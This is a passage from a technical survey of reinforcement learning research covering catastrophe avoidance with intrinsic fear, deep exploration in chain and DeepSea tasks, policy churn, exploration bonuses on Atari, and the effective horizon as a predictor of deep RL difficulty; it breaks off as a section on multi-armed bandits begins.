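Their remedy, intrinsic fear, stores the dangerous experience separately. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer, and it puts states from further back into a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model F, learns from equal numbers of each to predict whether a catastrophe is close. Q-learning then uses the target

r + max Q(s′, ·) − λF(s′)

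where λ sets the size of the penalty. (The published formula leaves out the discount factor.) Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep all of them, and they make up half of every batch however long ago they happened.

On Adventure Seeker, with a danger zone of five steps and λ = 40, the agents stopped falling within 14 episodes. On Cart-Pole, five steps was often too short because the pole could no longer be saved by then. The agents did better when the fear model gave moderate warnings earlier, so the researchers widened the zone to 20 steps.

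The fear model keeps old failures in the data, but it also gives the agent a new penalty that starts several steps before the fall. The experiments do not show how much each contributed to the improvement. Lipton and his co-authors also tried replaying catastrophic states more often without a fear model, and this did no better than ordinary DQN. If forgetting were the whole problem, the extra replay should have helped.

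Results on Atari were similarly mixed. With each lost life counted as a catastrophe, intrinsic fear raised scores on Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway. But on Seaquest the agents lost lives about as often as ordinary DQN. They seem to have lost fewer early on and later accepted more losses in exchange for points. Adding a penalty to the reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid the danger, because other rewards can outweigh it.

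The researchers prove that, with a perfect fear model, the penalty lowers average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. With λ = 40, this guarantee is meaningless once ε reaches 2.5%, because the permitted loss is then 1, the largest average reward possible. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the best policy rarely enters the danger zone.

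Intrinsic fear also requires someone to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, and it cannot prevent the first one. The earlier version adds that the method may fail where a single action can cause disaster from any state, because there is then no lead-up to the disaster to learn from. That limitation would apply to many of the worst actions a software agent can take, such as deleting a database.

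### Language models trained on their own attempts

GRPO does not bootstrap, so it cannot produce the divergence in the two-state example. Loss of plasticity is harder to rule out. Bu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found it in on-policy agents. They also cite later work that used resets and distillation to keep a PPO-trained policy able to learn.

Forgetting could also occur without any value estimates. GRPO trains on fresh attempts by the current model, so once the model stops making a dangerous mistake, no attempt receives a low score for it. Training on other tasks could then gradually bring the mistake back. The usual penalty for drifting from a reference copy may not help, because if that copy dates from before the model learned to avoid the mistake, the penalty pushes the model back towards making it.

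Unlike the designers of Adventure Seeker, developers choose the prompts, so they can keep dangerous situations in the training data after the model handles them well. This is harder when the danger appears only many steps into a task, because the model's earlier actions then determine whether it comes up. Lipton's toy experiments cannot show how quickly a large pretrained model would forget, because their networks had a single hidden layer of 128 units and no pretraining.

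## Random exploration in tasks with distant rewards

The agents described so far met a reward or a danger and then misjudged or forgot it. An agent can also fail because it never reaches the reward. The proof that tabular Q-learning converges assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In some very small tasks, an agent that explores at random would need billions of episodes to try them all even once.

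### A chain of correct steps

The simplest such task is a chain, a row of n cells with a reward at the far end. In each cell, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent with no information chooses between them at random, so it makes n correct moves in a row with probability 2^−n. That is 1 in 1,024 for n = 10 and about 1 in a billion for n = 30, although a table for the 30-cell task needs only 60 entries. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and researchers have proposed alternatives such as the effective horizon, which measures roughly how far ahead an agent must plan.

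The agent learns nothing from failed attempts about where the reward is. It has to reach the reward once by chance before the reward's value can start to spread back along the chain, as it did in Murphy's corridor.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid version called DeepSea. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. The bottom right corner holds a chest, which the agent opens by choosing right once more when it gets there. The chest contains either treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives −1. A single move left on the way puts the chest out of reach for the rest of the episode. Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N, which adds up to −0.01 over the whole trip, so the best possible return is 0.99 if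 the chest holds treasure.

Two details make the task hard to solve by accident. Moving right is penalized, so until the agent opens the chest, moving left appears better. The action labels also vary at random, so action 1 means left in some cells and right in others. A neural network's shared weights can lead it to prefer the same action in many states, and without the shuffled labels, a network that happened to prefer "right" everywhere would solve the task at once.

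An agent that acts at random needs about 2^N episodes to open the chest. For N = 50 that is about 1.1 quadrillion. Osband and colleagues give a quintillion, which is roughly a thousand times too many. An agent that moved right whenever it knew how would need at most 50 episodes and 25.5 on average, because in each episode it would learn which action moves right in at least one new diagonal cell.

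The odds are this low only because the agent chooses each action with equal probability. An agent that already chose correctly 90% of the time would complete 30 steps about once in 24 attempts, which is why a language model's pretrained prior can make a large difference.

### Exploring over many steps

Most agents that learn action values explore ε-greedily. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimated value. In DeepSea this is worse than always acting at random. Once the agent has learned that moving right is penalized, it prefers left and moves right only by random choice. With ε = 0.1, this happens on 5% of steps. Repeating six right moves whose penalty it has already learned would alone take 64 million episodes on average.

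An optimism bonus is an extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely visited, such as β/√n for a state visited n times, where β sets the size of the bonus. Q-learning treats the bonus like any other reward, so a large bonus in an unexplored cell raises the value of the cell before it, then of the one before that, until the first step towards it looks worthwhile from the starting state. In DeepSea, an agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it has looked inside will open it within N episodes.

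The bonus has to spread back in this way to be useful. Osband and colleagues call exploration myopic if the agent values only the information its next action will provide. A myopic agent would learn the labels in the top left cell and then stop moving right, because doing so again incurs a penalty and provides no immediate new information.

Randomised value functions achieve a similar effect without a bonus. The agent keeps a distribution over value functions that fit its experience, samples one at the start of each episode, and acts greedily on it throughout the episode. Before the agent has opened the chest, about half of the sampled functions assign treasure to it. In those episodes the agent moves right whenever it knows how, so it learns the best policy within 2N episodes in expectation.

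The agent must keep the same draw of values for the whole episode. Osband and colleagues mention a tabular algorithm from 1998 that drew new values at every step and therefore did not explore deeply. In DeepSea, this would again make each step a coin toss, and the chance of reaching the reward would be 2^−N. An ε-greedy agent has the same problem because its random moves are independent. A bonus or a single draw gives the agent a reason to keep going in one direction.

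In tabular tasks, theorists can bound the regret of both methods, which is the reward the agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. These bounds grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the task, but they can be a poor guide to practical settings. *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2021) compares three such algorithms on DeepSea. With bonuses of the size the theory prescribes, none learned anything even for N = 5, where a random agent opens the chest about once in 32 episodes. The researchers had to make the bonuses 70,000 times smaller. With tuning, the choice between the methods seems to matter less. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) reports similar performance from the best randomised and bonus-based versions on a 10-by-10 DeepSea.

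### DeepSea with neural networks

A neural network doesn't by itself provide a distribution over value functions. A common substitute is to train several networks on different random resamplings of the agent's experience and use one of them to act in each episode. But as *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) points out, early experience in DeepSea contains no rewards, so resampling it does not produce optimistic value estimates for states the agent has not visited.

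*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) addresses this by adding the output of a second network, with fixed random weights, to the output of each trained network. Training cancels out these random outputs where the agent has data. Elsewhere, the networks' predictions still differ, and some will overestimate the value of unexplored cells.

For N = 20, the 2026 paper reports that this method, with 20 trained networks and 20 fixed ones, needed about 5,210 episodes on average. A random agent would need about a million. The idealised randomised learner would need around 40, but it is given everything about the grid in advance except the labels and the contents of the chest. The chain failure therefore persists when a network replaces the table, and the remedy still works, though it takes many more episodes than in the ideal case.

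### Policy churn

Although random exploration is unlikely to reach distant rewards, deep agents have learned many Atari games with ε as low as 0.01. This seems to be partly because unstable networks vary an agent's behaviour, though nobody designed them to.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much an agent's policy changes with each update. In a single state, the change from policy π to policy π′ is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities:

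W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

For an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, this measure is 1 if the update changes that action and 0 otherwise. Its average over states is the fraction of states in which the agent's action changes. The researchers named the phenomenon policy churn because much of the change does not improve the policy.

In Double DQN, a single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. In R2D2, an agent with a recurrent network and 192 parallel copies collecting experience, an update changed it in about 6% of states. A DQN agent makes around ten million updates, so it changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state. On Pong, the rate was still about 5% late in training, when the agent was arguably playing optimally.

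Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The answers ranged from one to a million, with a median of 1,000. The measured figure was about one, which few of them had expected.

To test whether churn helps agents explore, the researchers trained Double DQN on a range of Atari games in four ways, combining two settings for ε with two choices of network. ε fell from 1 over the first 2% of training, then stayed at either 0.01 or 0. The agent acted on either the current network, as usual, or the frozen target network, which changes only every 120,000 frames (7,500 updates).

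| | Agent acts on the current network | Agent acts on the frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | Standard performance | Sometimes worse |
| ε = 0 after the opening phase | Good performance in many games | Often collapses |

These games are nearly deterministic, so an agent following a fixed greedy policy would see almost the same episode every time. Churn supplied enough variety for many games even without random actions. Acting on the frozen network also delays the agent's use of what it has just learned, but Schaul and colleagues argue that a delay of 120,000 frames is too short to explain the collapse.

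The policy can change much less often than this and still help exploration. The researchers also gave the agent a separate network for choosing actions and varied how often they refreshed it. Refreshing it about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, although more frequent refreshes helped in some games.

### Why instability can help

When an ε-greedy agent takes a random action, its next greedy action often undoes the effect. When a network update changes the agent's preferred actions (churn), the effect lasts longer. The agent acts on its new preferences in every affected state until the next change, so it can follow an unusual route for several steps, much as if it were acting on a randomly drawn value function. Schaul and colleagues also expect churn to favour actions whose values are close to the best, which could help in games where a random action is often fatal.

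Churn, however, comes from noise in the updates and isn't inherently tied to what the agent has yet to learn. A well-designed randomised value function, by contrast, varies most where the agent has least data. If churn made the preferred action in each cell of an n-cell chain an independent coin toss, the agent would still reach the end with probability only 2^−n. Schaul and colleagues describe the consistency that churn provides as necessary for deep exploration but perhaps not sufficient.

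To find the cause of the churn, they paused training after 50 million frames and continued it under different conditions. Churn stayed high when the agent learned from a fixed policy's data, and when it learned from actual returns without bootstrapping. The only large drop came when they froze part of the network so that the remaining learning was linear. They conclude that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a nonlinear network in which an update can affect every state.

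By contrast, exact planning with a table in small tasks such as DeepSea changed the policy by a total of about 1 over the whole run, or about one switch per state. A tabular policy can also churn if two actions in a state have almost equal values and the agent updates them alternately. The preferred action can then switch with every update, but only in that state. The interference between states that makes deep agents forget dangers can therefore also help them explore.

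### The cost of churn

Churn, the change in a network's outputs for states outside the current training batch, also interferes with learning. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) study how churn alters the values and actions that the next update uses, which can cause further churn. Even PPO, which limits how far an update can move the policy, enforces the limit only on the states in the batch.

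Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states at each update and adds a penalty for changes there. For action values, the penalty is the average of

(Q(s, a; current weights) − Q(s, a; previous weights))²

CHAIN helped Double DQN learn faster and reach higher scores on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. With PPO, larger networks churned more, and CHAIN often improved their results substantially. On the simulated robot Ant, with layers four times the usual width, CHAIN raised the average return after ten million steps from 3,014 to 4,917.

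Churn could still be useful for exploration despite these gains, because CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it, and exploration seems to need only a fraction of the churn that networks produce. But Tang and Berseth did not test CHAIN on any game where an agent has to find a distant reward for itself, so their results don't show whether suppressing churn would make such a reward harder to find. Someone who makes training more stable should check that the agent still explores enough, since they could not tell from a smoother learning curve that the agent had stopped trying alternatives.

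### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is structured much like the chain. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player earns the first reward only after climbing down a ladder, jumping to a pole and then to a platform, climbing down another ladder, jumping over an enemy, and climbing a third ladder to a key. DQN with ε-greedy exploration still scored 0 after 200 million frames. Its network was presumably churning throughout, but that was not enough to find the key.

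Bonuses work much better here. Since an agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice, it cannot simply count its visits. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) uses a model that estimates how common each screen is. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before training on it once more and ρ′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

This gives the right answer for ordinary counts. If a screen appears once in the first 100, then ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101, so N = 1. The agent receives a bonus that shrinks as N grows. After 50 million frames, the agent with this bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the agent without it.

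Later bonuses use prediction error instead. In Random Network Distillation (RND), one network learns to predict the output of another that has fixed random weights. Its error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, so a bonus for large errors rewards the agent for finding new screens. Published scores on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 6,600 in 2016 to about 400,000 in 2019, but the agents also differed in network design, training time and access to the game.

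In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) removed most of these differences by adding each bonus to the same Rainbow agent. After 200 million frames, RND and two versions of the pseudo-count all averaged close to 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, far above ε-greedy exploration. RND was no better than the older pseudo-counts, though the test left out other techniques that had contributed to its original score.

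### Results on other games

The advantage largely disappeared in other games. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the study, found that bonuses performed about as well as ε-greedy exploration on five of six other games that the field considers hard to explore, and clearly worse on Gravitar.

Methods can score similarly because they all succeed or because they all fail. After 50 million frames, every method in the later study averaged about 33 points on Freeway, so an agent evidently doesn't need a bonus there. On Pitfall!, every method averaged below 0, so even the methods with bonuses failed.

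Across 60 Atari games, exploration bonuses helped on a few and did about as much harm on others. After 50 million frames, one of the pseudo-count agents averaged 19,228 points on Seaquest, compared with 4,916 for ε-greedy, but only 4.6 on Robotank, compared with 62.2. A bonus changes what the agent maximises, which can distract it when rewards are easy to find. NoisyNets, which adds noise to the network's weights without changing the reward, was the only method in the study to improve noticeably on ε-greedy across the full set, though it did worse than most of the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

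Taïga and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the game they had used to tune the bonuses. Retuning two of the bonuses on five other games did not change the overall result. Extending training to a billion frames did not change it either, and scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell. The exception was RND on Montezuma's Revenge, which continued to improve.

The researchers suggest that Rainbow's better learning had made some of the bonuses redundant. Several of these games were considered hard to explore because DQN with ε-greedy exploration could not master them. Rainbow replays surprising transitions more often, so it can learn from a reward it has found only a few times. If that explanation is right, DQN scored low on those games partly because it failed to learn from rare successes, though failing to find them would also produce low scores. In a chain of 30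 cells, better replay would not help, because a random agent would have no success to replay.

### Hard-exploration games in 2025 and 2026

Montezuma's Revenge remains difficult for agents that rely on exploration bonuses. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most such methods fail to score at all, a more negative assessment than Taïga and colleagues' results with Rainbow suggest. It proposes a bonus based on how much the agent's predictions improve, because a bonus for prediction error can attract an agent to random noise that it will never learn to predict. The new method made progress within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. A third method, NGU, scored nothing in 50 million steps, but the researchers had to reimplement it and stopped there because it ran slowly.

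Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, do not train an agent to explore. Their algorithm runs several copies of the game, often 32, and plays each one at random for a few steps. It then moves any copy that has lost a life to the position of the copy with the highest score. When scores are tied, as they usually are if rewards are rare, it chooses the position that RND rates as least familiar. If every copy has lost a life, it returns them all to an earlier position.

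If the agent can return to a saved position in the chain, the number of tries it needs no longer grows exponentially with the chain's length. An agent that could restart from the furthest cell it had reached would not have to repeat its earlier lucky moves, so it would need two tries per step on average, or about 60 tries for 30 cells instead of a billion episodes.

The search produces a record of successful play, and a second phase turns that record into a policy. The agent begins near the end of the record, where the reward is close, and starts from earlier points as it improves. Mhammedi and Cohan report the best scores yet on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods without game-specific knowledge, using about a tenth of the experience that bonus-based agents use for exploration. Many rival methods use such knowledge. *TopoExplore* (2026), for instance, still reads the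 room, the player's position and the number of keys in Montezuma's Revenge from the game's memory.

The final policy needs no resets and acts from the screen alone, but the search depends on a simulator that can save and restore its state. Neither a robot that has fallen down stairs nor a software agent that has sent an email can go back to a saved state. For tasks like these, developers would need a simulator accurate enough for the same sequence of actions to lead to the reward in both the simulator and the real task.

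## Whether tabular difficulty predicts deep-learning difficulty

Random exploration has almost no chance of reaching the end of a long chain, yet agents that explore at random have learned dozens of Atari games. It would be useful to know in advance which tasks resemble the chain. For a small task, researchers can compute several measures of difficulty exactly from a table of its states, actions and rewards. Testing whether these measures also predict how well a neural network will do requires tasks that are small enough to tabulate but still challenging for a deep agent. Two studies built collections of such tasks and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

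### Tables for 155 benchmark tasks

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, introduced BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated games) and 33 gridworlds from MiniGrid. For each task, a program tried every action in every reachable state and recorded the results in a table. The researchers kept the tables manageable by cutting episodes to between 10 and 200 steps, though the largest still have tens of millions of states. In most of the Atari tasks, each action lasts 30 frames, so the agent acts about twice a second. All the tasks are deterministic, which means that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

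The deep agents, PPO and DQN, did not use these tables. They trained for up to five million steps per task, learning from screen images in the Atari and Procgen tasks. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

In the worst case, only one sequence of actions earns a reward, and an agent may have to try about half of all possible sequences to find it. With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes about

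T · Aᵀ / 2 steps

For the first 50 moves of Freeway, a road-crossing game with three possible actions, the formula gives about 1.8 × 10²⁵ steps. PPO needed about 329,000 steps and DQN about 40,000.

### The values of random play

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan found a much better predictor: whether an agent would act optimally by always picking the action with the highest value under the random policy. That value is the average return from taking the action in the current state and then acting at random until the episode ends. Such an agent would act optimally in 104 of the 155 tasks.

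| | PPO solved the task | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the highest random-play value is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of those without it. Some of the 24 failures may be near misses, because the test generally required the agent to reach the best possible return exactly.

Random play is a good guide to the best action when better actions leave more ways to succeed, but a bad one when the best action succeeds only if particular actions follow it. For example, suppose that going left gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while going right leads to a choice of ten actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. Under random play, left has a value of 0.5 and right has a value of 0.1, although right is worth 1 to an agent that knows which action to take next. Looking one step further ahead,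 and assuming the agent takes the best of the ten actions, corrects the mistake. A few steps of lookahead are enough for most BRIDGE tasks, but a 200-step version of Breakout needs 105 steps.

### GORP and the effective horizon

Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, is a learning algorithm based on this property. It has two settings: k, the number of actions it plans ahead, and m, the number of times it tries each plan. It works as follows:

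1. List every possible sequence of k actions from the current state.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes that start with it and continue at random to the end.
3. Average the m returns and find the sequence with the highest average.
4. Keep the first action of that sequence permanently.
5. Replay the actions kept so far to reach the next state, and repeat until every step has an action.

GORP uses no neural network and no bootstrapping. Because the tasks are deterministic and start in a fixed state, the agent needs only a list of actions.

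For each of the T steps, GORP plays Aᵏ · m episodes of T steps, so its total cost is T² · Aᵏ · m. Writing m as a power of A turns this into

T² · Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H at which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It replaces the full episode length in the exponent of the number of steps needed. With four actions, 20-step episodes, k = 1 and m = 16, H is 3 and GORP needs 25,600 steps, compared with about 11 trillion in the worst case.

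The number of tries GORP needs depends on how much the actions' random-play values differ. If only one sequence earns a reward of 1, as in the chain, the correct first action's value is only 1/Aᵀ⁻¹ higher than the others'. GORP needs roughly Aᵀ⁻¹ tries to detect this difference, so the effective horizon H is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns its own reward of 1, the correct first action is much easier to detect, and H grows only with the logarithm of T. The same is true if the agent receives the sum of those rewards at the end, because GORP's random play continues to the end of the episode. Delayed rewards are therefore not hard to learn from in themselves, provided partial success still earns something.

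Among the tasks each agent solved, the number of steps implied by H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. These correlations are about as high as the one between PPO and DQN, 0.77. A bound based on the number of states, derived for agents with exploration bonuses, had correlations of only 0.26 with PPO and 0.31 with DQN.

The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each agent would succeed at all, using the cut-off that best fit the data. Always guessing success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN. The bound based on the number of states did little better, at 67% and 77%.

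Some individual tasks illustrate the difference:

| Task | States | Steps implied by H | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 20 moves | 1,270 | 683,000 | 48,000 | 123,000 |
| Breakout, 30 moves | 2,800 | 60 billion | Not solved | Not solved |
| Freeway, 70 moves | 70,200 | 111 million | 1.14 million | 185,000 |
| Alien, 10 moves | 797,000 | 2.8 million | Not solved | 63,000 |

PPO and DQN could no longer solve Breakout when it was extended by ten moves, although the longer version has only 2,800 states. Both solved a version of Freeway with 25 times as many states. In Alien, by contrast, PPO failed on a task that DQN solved easily, so no measure computed from the task alone could predict both results.

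The researchers could not tabulate full-length Atari games, but they could run GORP on them. GORP outperformed both deep agents in two of seven such games and one of the agents in three more. This suggests that their findings in the shortened tasks aren't just a result of cutting the games short.

### Shaped rewards and pretrained policies

Unlike the worst-case bound, the effective horizon depends on the rewards and on how the agent starts out, so it can in principle be used to predict the effect of changing them.

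Reward shaping adds hints to a reward that is otherwise rare. Each step's reward becomes

R(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ scores how promising a state looks, for example by its distance from the goal or the number of doors the agent has opened. Over an episode the extra terms cancel except at the two ends, and the method aims to leave the best policy unchanged. The hints make good actions stand out more under random play, so GORP needs fewer tries and H falls.

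Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the effective horizon predicts how reward shaping changes training time, using 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN, whereas assuming that shaping made no difference would have been off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9. Laidlaw and colleagues nevertheless describe their predictions as accurate. For DQN, a simpler measure of how far ahead an agent must plan if it ignores all later rewards had a higher correlation, at 0.70. The effective horizon explains why shaping can help, but it predicted the size of the effect poorly on these tasks.

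GORP can account for pretraining by replacing random play with the pretrained policy. In a 30-step chain, a policy that picks the correct action 90% of the time reduces the tries GORP needs per plan from half a billion to about 21, and H from about 30 to about 5. A policy that picked the correct action only 10% of the time would do worse than random play.

The researchers started PPO from pretrained policies on 82 tasks. For Atari they trained these policies to imitate human players, and for Procgen they trained them on other levels. They report that the effective horizon predicted the change in training time well. They kept the policies from giving any action a probability close to zero, so the test does not cover pretrained policies that almost never choose the right action.

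A result about language models shows why ranking actions correctly is not enough for random-play values. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies maths problems where a model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The random-play value of a token is the probability of reaching a correct answer if every later token is chosen at random. This is above zero exactly when a correct answer is still reachable, so always picking the token with the highest value leads to a correct answer.

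The proof assumes that these values are exact. If only one ten-token answer is correct and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the correct first token has a value of about 5 × 10⁻⁴³. No realistic number of random attempts could distinguish this from zero. The practical algorithm from He and colleagues, ROVER, therefore relies on a pretrained model to guide its search through the possible continuations, so its success also depends on that model's coverage.

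### Tasks with random outcomes

GORP has to return to the same state by replaying its earlier actions, which it cannot do reliably if outcomes are random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, modified the BRIDGE tasks so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP then solved only 26 of the 155 tasks.

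Their replacement, SQIRL, also collects data by random play, but it trains a neural network to predict the returns. The network can then estimate values in states the agent has never visited twice. SQIRL looks further ahead by bootstrapping from these estimates for a few rounds. The researchers also redefined the effective horizon for random tasks, using returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = k + log_A(1/Δ²)

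k is again the depth of lookahead, and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best. Halving Δ quadruples the amount of data the formula implies.

SQIRL solved 69 of the modified tasks, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved 85% of the tasks that both deep agents solved, and none that both failed. Among tasks that both algorithms solved, training times had a rank correlation of 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO but only 0.48 for PPO and DQN. Much of what the deep agents achieved therefore required only random exploration, a network that generalises to similar states, and at most five steps of lookahead.

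This is weaker evidence that tabular difficulty predicts deep-learning difficulty, because the researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each task and the correlations compare one algorithm's training time with another's, not with a measure calculated in advance.

### The same task as an image or a vector

Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, were much less optimistic. Their software library, Pharos, can present the same task to an agent as an image or as a vector that fully describes the state. The underlying table does not change, so any difference in performance must come from the observations or the network that processes them.

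Alongside the effective horizon, they used two older measures from tabular theory. The diameter is the number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, on average and by the quickest policy:

D = max over s, s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π]

It measures how hard it is to visit every state, and it takes no account of rewards. The suboptimality gap measures how much the agent loses by taking a particular action once and acting optimally afterwards:

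Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a first and then following that policy. The gap, Δ(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), is harder to detect from noisy experience when it is small, so theorists measure difficulty by adding up 1/Δ over the suboptimal actions. A gap of 0.1, as in Sutton and Barto's task, adds 10 to the total, and a gap of 0.5 adds 2.

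Both measures can fail to reflect how hard random exploration is. In a 30-cell chain, the quickest route to the end takes only about 30 steps. If the agent has just enough time to get there, any wrong move loses the full reward, so the gaps in value between the best action and the others are large and easy to detect. The effective horizon is long because it depends on the differences in value between actions under random play, not under the best policy.

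The study covered four families of tasks. Two were gridworlds with fewer than 100 states: a simple grid and frozen lake, where the agent must avoid holes. The other two were simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout, the largest of which had millions of states. The researchers varied features such as the size of the grid, the number of cars and the width of the paddle. They also included versions where the environment sometimes replaced or repeated the agent's actions, for a total of 84 tasks.

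They then fitted linear models to predict DQN's total regret from the three tabular measures, adjusting for task family and observation type where relevant. R² is the share of the variation in regret that a model accounts for.

| Tasks included in the model | R² |
|---|---|
| All tasks, images and vectors | 0.09 |
| All tasks, images only | 0.3 |
| All tasks, vectors only | 0.6 |
| Frozen lake | 0.96 |
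| Breakout | 0.92 |
| Freeway | 0.67 |
| Simple grid | 0.42 |

The type of observation sometimes decided whether the agent learned at all. On a four-by-four frozen lake without random actions, DQN's average return was 0.98 with vectors and 0.00 with images. On Breakout, DQN did better with images, averaging 49.8 in one version compared with 34.4 with vectors. Conserva and colleagues suggest that networks may perform poorly on the long vectors needed to describe many objects, but they could not confirm this. The results do not seem to be specific to DQN, since PPO's performance correlated with DQN's at 0.81.

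This reversal helps to explain why the pooled model's R² is only 0.09. The model assumes that images change regret by the same amount in every family, so if they raise regret in small grids and lower it in Breakout, the two effects largely cancel. It also assumes that each tabular measure has the same effect in every family. The low R² therefore shows that one simple formula does not fit all four families, but the tables may still contain useful information.

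The high figures for single families also call for caution. For frozen lake, the model fitted five coefficients to only six tasks, each with two types of observation. In Freeway, the type of observation was the only significant predictor, so the R² of 0.67 is weak evidence for the tabular measures. In the simple grid, the diameter was significant but did not capture the effect of penalties, which Conserva and colleagues consider crucial there.

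### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies measured different outcomes. The outcome was total regret in Pharos and the number of steps before an agent found an optimal policy in BRIDGE, where the correlations left out tasks the agent never solved. An agent that quickly reaches 90% of the best return and stays there has low regret but never solves the task by BRIDGE's standard, while one that earns nothing until it suddenly finds the best policy has high regret but solves the task.

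The tasks in BRIDGE also varied much more in difficulty than those in Pharos. The effective horizon implies about 800 steps for the easiest version of Atlantis in BRIDGE and more than 10⁷³ for the longest version of Breakout. Even a rough measure can rank tasks that differ this much. Pharos mostly compared variants of the same four tasks, where smaller influences can easily change the ranking. Two-thirds of its tasks also had random or repeated actions, which the original effective horizon did not cover.

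Laidlaw and colleagues gave their agents only one type of observation per task, so their data can't be used to measure how much the observation type mattered. But most of their tasks used images, and the effective horizon still predicted performance well, so tabular measures can be useful even when agents learn from images. The failure on a 16-cell frozen lake may be partly due to a network or training settings that were poorly suited to that task, since Conserva and colleagues tuned the settings for each family of tasks and gave the agents only 50,000 steps in the small ones.

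The squared rank correlation for PPO in BRIDGE is about 0.66, close to the R² of 0.6 for vectors in Pharos. The two figures measure different things, and the Pharos model had additional predictors, but their closeness suggests that the studies disagree less about tabular measures than their conclusions imply.

### What a table can forecast

The effective horizon predicts reasonably well which tasks will be hard for a randomly exploring agent when the observations and learning algorithm are held fixed. It is most useful when the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and it can reveal a cause that a designer could change, such as a reward that gives no credit for partial success.

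Measures of tabular difficulty cannot predict how much a network will gain or lose by generalising. In a 30-move version of Pong, the effective horizon implies that learning takes about 5 billion steps, and GORP needed more than 80 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill in later rallies, while GORP had to work out every step separately. On the frozen lake, by contrast, a network given images failed at a task that tabular Q-learning handled easily. The measures also cannot account for the forgetting of dangers that Lipton and colleagues observed, because it comes from shared parameters and not from the task.

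These measures also apply only to the reward used to calculate them. If that is a proxy reward, a short effective horizon may mean that an exploit is easy to find, not that the agent will easily learn what the designer wants. In a small task, a researcher can calculate the measure separately for the proxy reward and the true objective. If a task is too large to tabulate, a researcher can still run GORP as long as the task is deterministic and the agent can restart it many times, but this finds out how hard the task is by trial and error instead of predicting it.

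## Language models choosing between uncertain options

Random exploration fails on a long chain because the reward is many steps away, but an agent can also fail to explore when every reward is one step away. Researchers usually study this with the multi-armed bandit, a task named after the slot machine. It has a single state and several actions, called arms. Each arm gives a random reward from its own fixed distribution, which the agent does not know, and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. A table for this task needs one entry per arm. Because choices don't affect later states or rewards, the agent has nothing to plan and no later value to bootstrap from. It only has to decide how often to try arms that currently look worse.

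If μ* is the mean reward of the best arm and μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the arm chosen in round t, the expected regret over T rounds is

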